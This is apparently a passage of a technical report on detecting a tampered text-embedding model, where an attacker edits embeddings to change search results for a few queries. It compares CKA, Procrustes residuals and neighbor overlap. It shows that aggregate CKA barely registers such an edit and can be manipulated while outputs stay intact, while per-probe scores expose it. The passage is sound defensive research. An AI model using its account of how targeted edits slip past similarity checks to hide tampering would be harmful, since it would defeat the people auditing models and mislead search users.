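Let the rows of a matrix X be the reference model's embeddings of n probes, and the rows of Y the suspect model's embeddings of the same probes. In both matrices, subtract the average embedding from every row. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, is then

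$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. K_ij is the dot product of the reference model's embeddings of probes i and j, and L_ij is the same quantity for the suspect model. CKA is therefore the cosine between these two tables of similarities, and it equals 1 when the tables are proportional.

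Orthogonal Procrustes distance, the difference left after the best rotation, is

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{R^{\top}R=I}\|Y-XR\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\|X^{\top}Y\|_*$$

The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) first scales each matrix to a Frobenius norm of 1, which keeps the distance between 0 and 2.

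Nearest-neighbor overlap is the share of a probe's k nearest neighbors in one model that are also among its k nearest neighbors in the other. Some researchers instead use Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared neighbors by the number of distinct neighbors across both models. If k is ten and the models share five neighbors for a probe, the overlap is 50% and the Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or 33%.

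All three measures stay the same when the whole space is rotated or reflected, when every embedding is shifted by the same vector, and when every embedding is rescaled by the same factor, provided neighbor overlap uses Euclidean distances. Neighbor overlap also stays the same under any other change that leaves the neighbor lists intact. *POUR*, a 2025 paper on making models forget, proves that slightly stretching some directions more than others changes CKA only slightly.

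An older family of measures, based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation, which makes it too insensitive for this purpose. Kornblith and colleagues show that no measure of this kind can find meaningful similarities when the embeddings have more entries than there are data points, because a linear map can then turn almost any set of vectors into any other. BGE-M3's embeddings have 1,024 entries, so a CCA score on 1,000 probes would be useless to a defender.

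### Why it helps to ignore a rotation

Rotating queries and documents together leaves every search result unchanged, because (Rq)·(Rd) = q·d for any rotation R. But it can move the embeddings a long way. A rotation that turns every vector by 30 degrees moves each one by 0.518, more than the 0.358 that the edited query moves in the retrieval example. A defender who compares raw distances would see the harmless movement and could easily overlook the edit. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) notes that CKA stays near 1 after a pure rotation, however low the cosine similarity between a text's old and new vectors.

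Some evidence suggests that a rotation can explain much of the difference between two embedding models. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) considered a search system that switches from MiniLM to MPNet but keeps its old document vectors. On a collection of a million news texts, searching the MiniLM vectors with MPNet queries gave 65.2% of the recall that MPNet achieved with its own document vectors. After a rotation fitted on 20,000 texts, the figure was 97.4%. The starting figure is surprisingly high for two models whose vectors have different lengths (384 and 768 entries), so the size of the gain is uncertain. The result after rotation is more informative, and it was similar on two other text collections, at 96.8% and 95.3%.

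Vejendla examined the 1% to 5% of news queries that still failed after alignment and found that they mostly involved rare entities or texts on the border between two subjects, which had moved more than the rest. An attacker might well target a rare product or an obscure company, so a defender could have trouble telling a query affected by the edit from a harmless failure.

Fine-tuning can also do far more than rotate the space. In the chemistry model ChEmbed, it spread preprint passages out and changed most of their ten nearest neighbors. A shared shift and a rescaling, which don't affect CKA or Procrustes distance, could explain the spread but not the changed neighbors.

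### One reversed vector among 1,000

Suppose an edit changes the embedding of one probe from x_j to −x_j and changes nothing else. This moves the embedding a distance of 2, the largest possible between vectors of length 1. Suppose also, to simplify the algebra, that the average embedding is zero.

The reversal flips the sign of probe j's similarity to each other probe. In the table of similarities, that affects one row and one column, and their shared entry K_jj stays the same. Each flipped entry lowers the numerator of CKA by 2K_ij². The denominator stays the same, so

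$$\mathrm{CKA}=1-\frac{4\sum_{i\neq j}K_{ij}^2}{\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}^2}$$

The numerator is a sum over one row of a table with n rows. For a typical probe, that row contains about 1/n of the total, so CKA falls by at most about 4/n. With 1,000 probes, CKA is still about 0.996. If the embeddings are spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions, it is 0.998, because about half of the total then comes from the probes' similarities with themselves. Subtracting the new average embedding changes the result by about 4/n², or 0.000004 for 1,000 probes.

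If the embedding moves a distance m in a typical direction, CKA falls by roughly m²/n. For the query in the retrieval example, the drop is 0.00013, even though the move changes the query's top result.

If the edit reverses k typical probes instead of one, CKA is approximately (1 − 2k/n)²:

| Reversed probes out of 1,000 | CKA |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 0.960 |
| 33 | 0.872 |
| 500 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 |

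CKA returns to 1 in the last row because reversing every embedding is one of the transformations it ignores.

For comparison, the defender needs to know how far benign training lowers CKA. No one seems to have published a CKA value comparing a text embedding model with its own fine-tuned version. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues calculated linear CKA for ChEmbed but reported only its direction, which agreed with the ten-neighbor result. They didn't use it for statistical inference because the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, was strongly biased with 800 passages per group.

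The nearest substitute is the average CKA change of 12.9% that Raju found between language models and their instruction-tuned versions. That is about 32 times the effect of reversing one probe, so an edit would have to reverse 33 of 1,000 probes to match it. If the edit instead moved each probe it affected by 0.358, it would have to affect nearly all of them.

Adding probes makes the problem worse. With 10,000 probes, the edit in the retrieval example lowers CKA by only 0.000013. Running one of the models in BF16, which moved embeddings by 0.0063 in the rounding experiment described earlier, would lower CKA by roughly 0.00004 regardless of the number of probes, so changing the number format would affect CKA more than the edit does.

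A different kernel doesn't solve this. With a narrow-bandwidth Gaussian kernel, CKA counts only close neighbors as similar, but an edit to one probe still alters only one row and one column of the table, so for a typical probe the effect remains of order 1/n. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) also found that this version was more sensitive than linear CKA to which images were sampled, and still varied slightly more with 30,000 images than linear CKA did with 10,000.

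### The same edit in the scores of single probes

The edit is easy to find if the defender doesn't add up the results. After a Procrustes alignment, each probe has a residual, the distance between its embedding in the suspect model and its rotated embedding from the reference model:

$$r_i=\|y_i-x_iR\|$$

If the defender fits the rotation on a separate set of ordinary texts that the edit doesn't affect, the reversed probe has a residual of 2 and every other probe has a residual of 0. This remains true if a benign update has also rotated the whole space, because the alignment removes that rotation.

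The edit also changes the nearest-neighbor lists. The reversed probe's nearest neighbors become its farthest, so none of its original ten stay on its list. Other probes' lists change only where the reversed probe drops out or appears. With 1,000 probes, about 30 of the 10,000 list entries change, 10 of them on the reversed probe's own list.

*Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) introduced PNKA, a counterpart of CKA that scores each probe separately. It compares a probe's similarities to all the other probes in one model with its similarities to them in the other model. In the table below, the per-probe score is the cosine between these two lists of similarities, excluding the probe's similarity to itself.

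| Measure | Score for all 1,000 probes | Reversed probe | Typical other probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA and its per-probe counterpart | 0.996 | −1 | 0.998 |
| Procrustes distance (0 to 2) and residual | 0.004 | 2 | 0 |
| Ten-neighbor overlap | 99.7% | 0% | 100% |

The defender needs enough texts to fit the rotation reliably. If the defender fits it to the same 1,000 probes and the embeddings have 1,024 entries, the rotation can absorb part of the edit. For evenly spread embeddings, the reversed probe's residual falls to about 1 and a typical other probe's rises to about 0.03. The edit is still obvious, but a weaker one on top of fine-tuning might not be. With 10,000 probes, the best rotation for a typical reversed probe leaves everything in place, and the residual is again 2.

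With one number per probe, the defender can use the tests for a few large values described earlier, such as higher criticism, or check how concentrated the residuals are. Alignment improves the input to those tests, but they can still detect the edit only if at least one probe is an affected query.

Benign fine-tuning weakens the contrast, most clearly in the neighbor lists. If each of a passage's ten neighbors survives independently with a probability of 35.4%, as in ChEmbed's preprints, 1.3% of passages lose all ten. About 127 of 10,000 harmless probes would then look as if someone had reversed them, and the true number would probably be higher because some texts move more than others. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025), an economic history study, adapted a model of historical English to old patents and book titles, which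 changed the lists even more. The rank overlap between the original and adapted models was 0.119 for five neighbors and 0.071 for ten.

A defender can read a query's new neighbors to judge whether the model's stated purpose explains why they appeared. Documents are the most useful neighbors to read because they are the search results the attacker wants to change.

### Sensitivity and specificity

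Even among changes that affect many inputs, the measures differ in which ones they score as large. Ding and colleagues judged the measures by whether they respond to changes that affect what a model can do (sensitivity) and not to other changes (specificity). They worked mainly with BERT, a language model whose internal vectors resemble those of an embedding model.

One sensitivity test deleted principal components, the directions along which vectors vary, from BERT's last-layer vectors, starting with those that varied least. At each step, a simple classifier was trained on what remained to tell positive from negative film reviews. A deletion counted as detectable once a measure rated it as a larger change than the difference between two BERT models trained from different random starting points.

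| | CKA | Procrustes | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components deleted before the change was detectable | 97% | about 85% | about 55% |
| Classifier accuracy at that point (80% at the start) | 63% | 70% | 75% |
| Rank correlation with the loss of accuracy | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing by the time CKA registered the change.

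CKA is insensitive here because it multiplies squared singular values, which gives the strongest directions most of the weight. If a set of embeddings has two directions with singular values of 10 and 1, deleting the weaker one lowers CKA by 0.00005, while the scaled Procrustes distance is 0.0099, about 200 times as much. An edit that moves a query along a weak direction therefore lowers CKA by even less than the m²/n estimate.

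The CCA measure had poor specificity. Its distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different initializations was larger than its distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Despite the different initializations, CKA distinguished the seventh layer from the fourth and tenth, and Procrustes distance distinguished layers four or five apart. Across all the language tests, Procrustes distance had the highest average rank correlation with differences in behavior, at 0.580, compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for the CCA measure.

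None of the similarity measures did well on the hardest tests. Ding and colleagues trained 100 smaller BERT models that differed only in their random choices, then tested them on unusual questions about antonyms and numbers. The Spearman rank correlations were 0.204 to 0.243 for antonyms and 0.031 to 0.122 for numbers. The models handled these questions differently, but their vectors for ordinary sentences barely reflected the difference. A targeted edit presents a similar problem when the defender's probes are ordinary queries.

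### Outliers and vectors of fixed length

An earlier warning about CKA seems to contradict the 1/n result. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove that moving a single point can reduce CKA almost to zero. They consider two copies of the same vectors, in one of which some points have moved a distance c in one direction. If c grows without limit and only one typical point has moved, CKA approaches approximately

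$$\frac{\sqrt{D}}{n}$$

where D, the participation ratio, estimates how many directions the vectors use. With 10,000 points and a D of 100, the limit is 0.001.

The two results differ because of how far the point moves. In this example, CKA falls to 0.7 only when the point ends up about 32 times as far from the center as an ordinary one. Davari and colleagues moved single image vectors by up to 5,000 in their experiment, and they acknowledge that the distance needed is relatively high. A vector scaled to length 1 can move by at most 2, so it can't become such an outlier. Models that don't scale their embeddings lack this protection. If the search system uses cosine similarity, the defender should therefore scale the vectors before calculating CKA, because a change in length alone would not affect the search results.

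Fixed length offers much less protection when many points move together. In another experiment, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two neighboring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved the second cube away from the first. The arrangement within each cube stayed the same, but CKA soon dropped below 0.2. A typical point lies about 9 from its cube's center, and I calculate from the cubes' dimensions that the drop happens at a distance of about 11. Unit vectors can move that far relative to their length.

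For the defender, this mainly causes false alarms. A benign update could shift all queries relative to all documents, or all Korean texts relative to English ones, without changing much within each group. CKA on a mixed set of probes could then fall sharply. Calculating CKA or fitting an alignment separately for each group would avoid these false alarms.

Davari and colleagues also trained an image classifier to produce chosen CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs nearly the same. In most of the trials with linear CKA, the CKA values changed drastically, but accuracy only fell from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. They advise caution with CKA when nobody knows or controls how a model was made, such as a downloaded model. A high CKA is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a model, even aside from the dilution of small edits.

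### High CKA and different search results

The largest comparison of such measures is Klabunde, Wald and colleagues' *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of 24 measures on 14 model architectures. Its six tests check, for example, whether a measure can distinguish models trained on correct labels from models trained on random labels, and whether it tracks differences in individual predictions. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and 11th for models trained on graphs, such as citation networks.

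The ranking of the measures also depends on the test. For BERT models trained on film reviews, the Jaccard similarity of neighbor lists correlated at 0.54 with differences in the models' predictions, compared with 0.48 for CKA and 0.40 for Procrustes distance. Jaccard similarity was the best of the three at separating models that relied on different shortcuts in the training data, but the worst at separating models trained on random labels. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that some tasks may need specialized measures.

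Neighbor overlap is more relevant to search than CKA is. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2024) compared 19 embedding models on five document collections, using linear CKA and the Jaccard similarity of the top ten results for 25 queries. Three models, bge-large, UAE and mxbai, had almost perfect CKA with one another. But even the most similar models had Jaccard similarities only somewhat above 0.6, and most pairs were below 0.5. For lists of ten, a similarity of 0.6 means about 7.5 shared results, and 0.5 means about 6.7.

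The gap between CKA and the overlap in retrieved results was wider on large collections. An embedding model based on Mistral had high CKA similarity to OpenAI's models, but the Jaccard similarity between its results and those of text-embedding-3-large was at most about 0.6 on the smaller collections. On the largest, which has 171,000 documents and is still smaller than many real collections, it was 0.18, or about three shared results out of ten.

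A result in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) helps explain this. If two models' distances between texts differ by random amounts with standard deviation σ, and the distances vary with standard deviation ς, CKA falls by about σ²/(2ς²). Random differences a tenth as large as the overall spread therefore lower CKA by only 0.005. But the tenth and eleventh results for a query may be separated by much less than a tenth of the spread, so the same differences can easily change the top ten. Conversely, if one model's distances are a stretched version of the other's, with the order intact, every neighbor list stays the same while CKA falls.

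CKA works better as a summary of overall change. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions, with fine-tuned versions from 48 training runs. CKA ranked the runs almost perfectly by how much of the model's general ability survived, with a rank correlation of 0.960. The average movement of the embeddings did nearly as well, at −0.919, and the study found no reliable difference between the two measures. These results support using CKA to check whether fine-tuning has damaged a model's general ability, but finding an edit that leaves that ability intact is a different task.

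A defender could use the same approach to learn how benign training changes a model. In *Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports*, Luisto, Petäinen and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of a Finnish language model on 11 sets of texts, including medical reports, laws and film subtitles. They then compared every layer of each copy with the original, using CKA and Procrustes analysis. A defender who did this for BGE-M3 and kept the residual of each probe would see which queries' embeddings ordinary training tends to move furthest.

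No published study appears to have tested CKA, Procrustes distance or neighbor overlap on an embedding model edited for a few chosen queries. All six ReSi tests concern broader differences between models or between layers. The closest experiment, in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026), disturbed 2% of a set of vectors and left the rest unchanged. It used 1,000 artificial points and 10,000 image vectors. It counted a measure as reliable if the score stayed close to 1, so a measure that overlooks one edited query in 1,000 would meet that standard. The measures the paper recommends compare only the order of distances, and the share of disturbed points limits how far their scores can fall.
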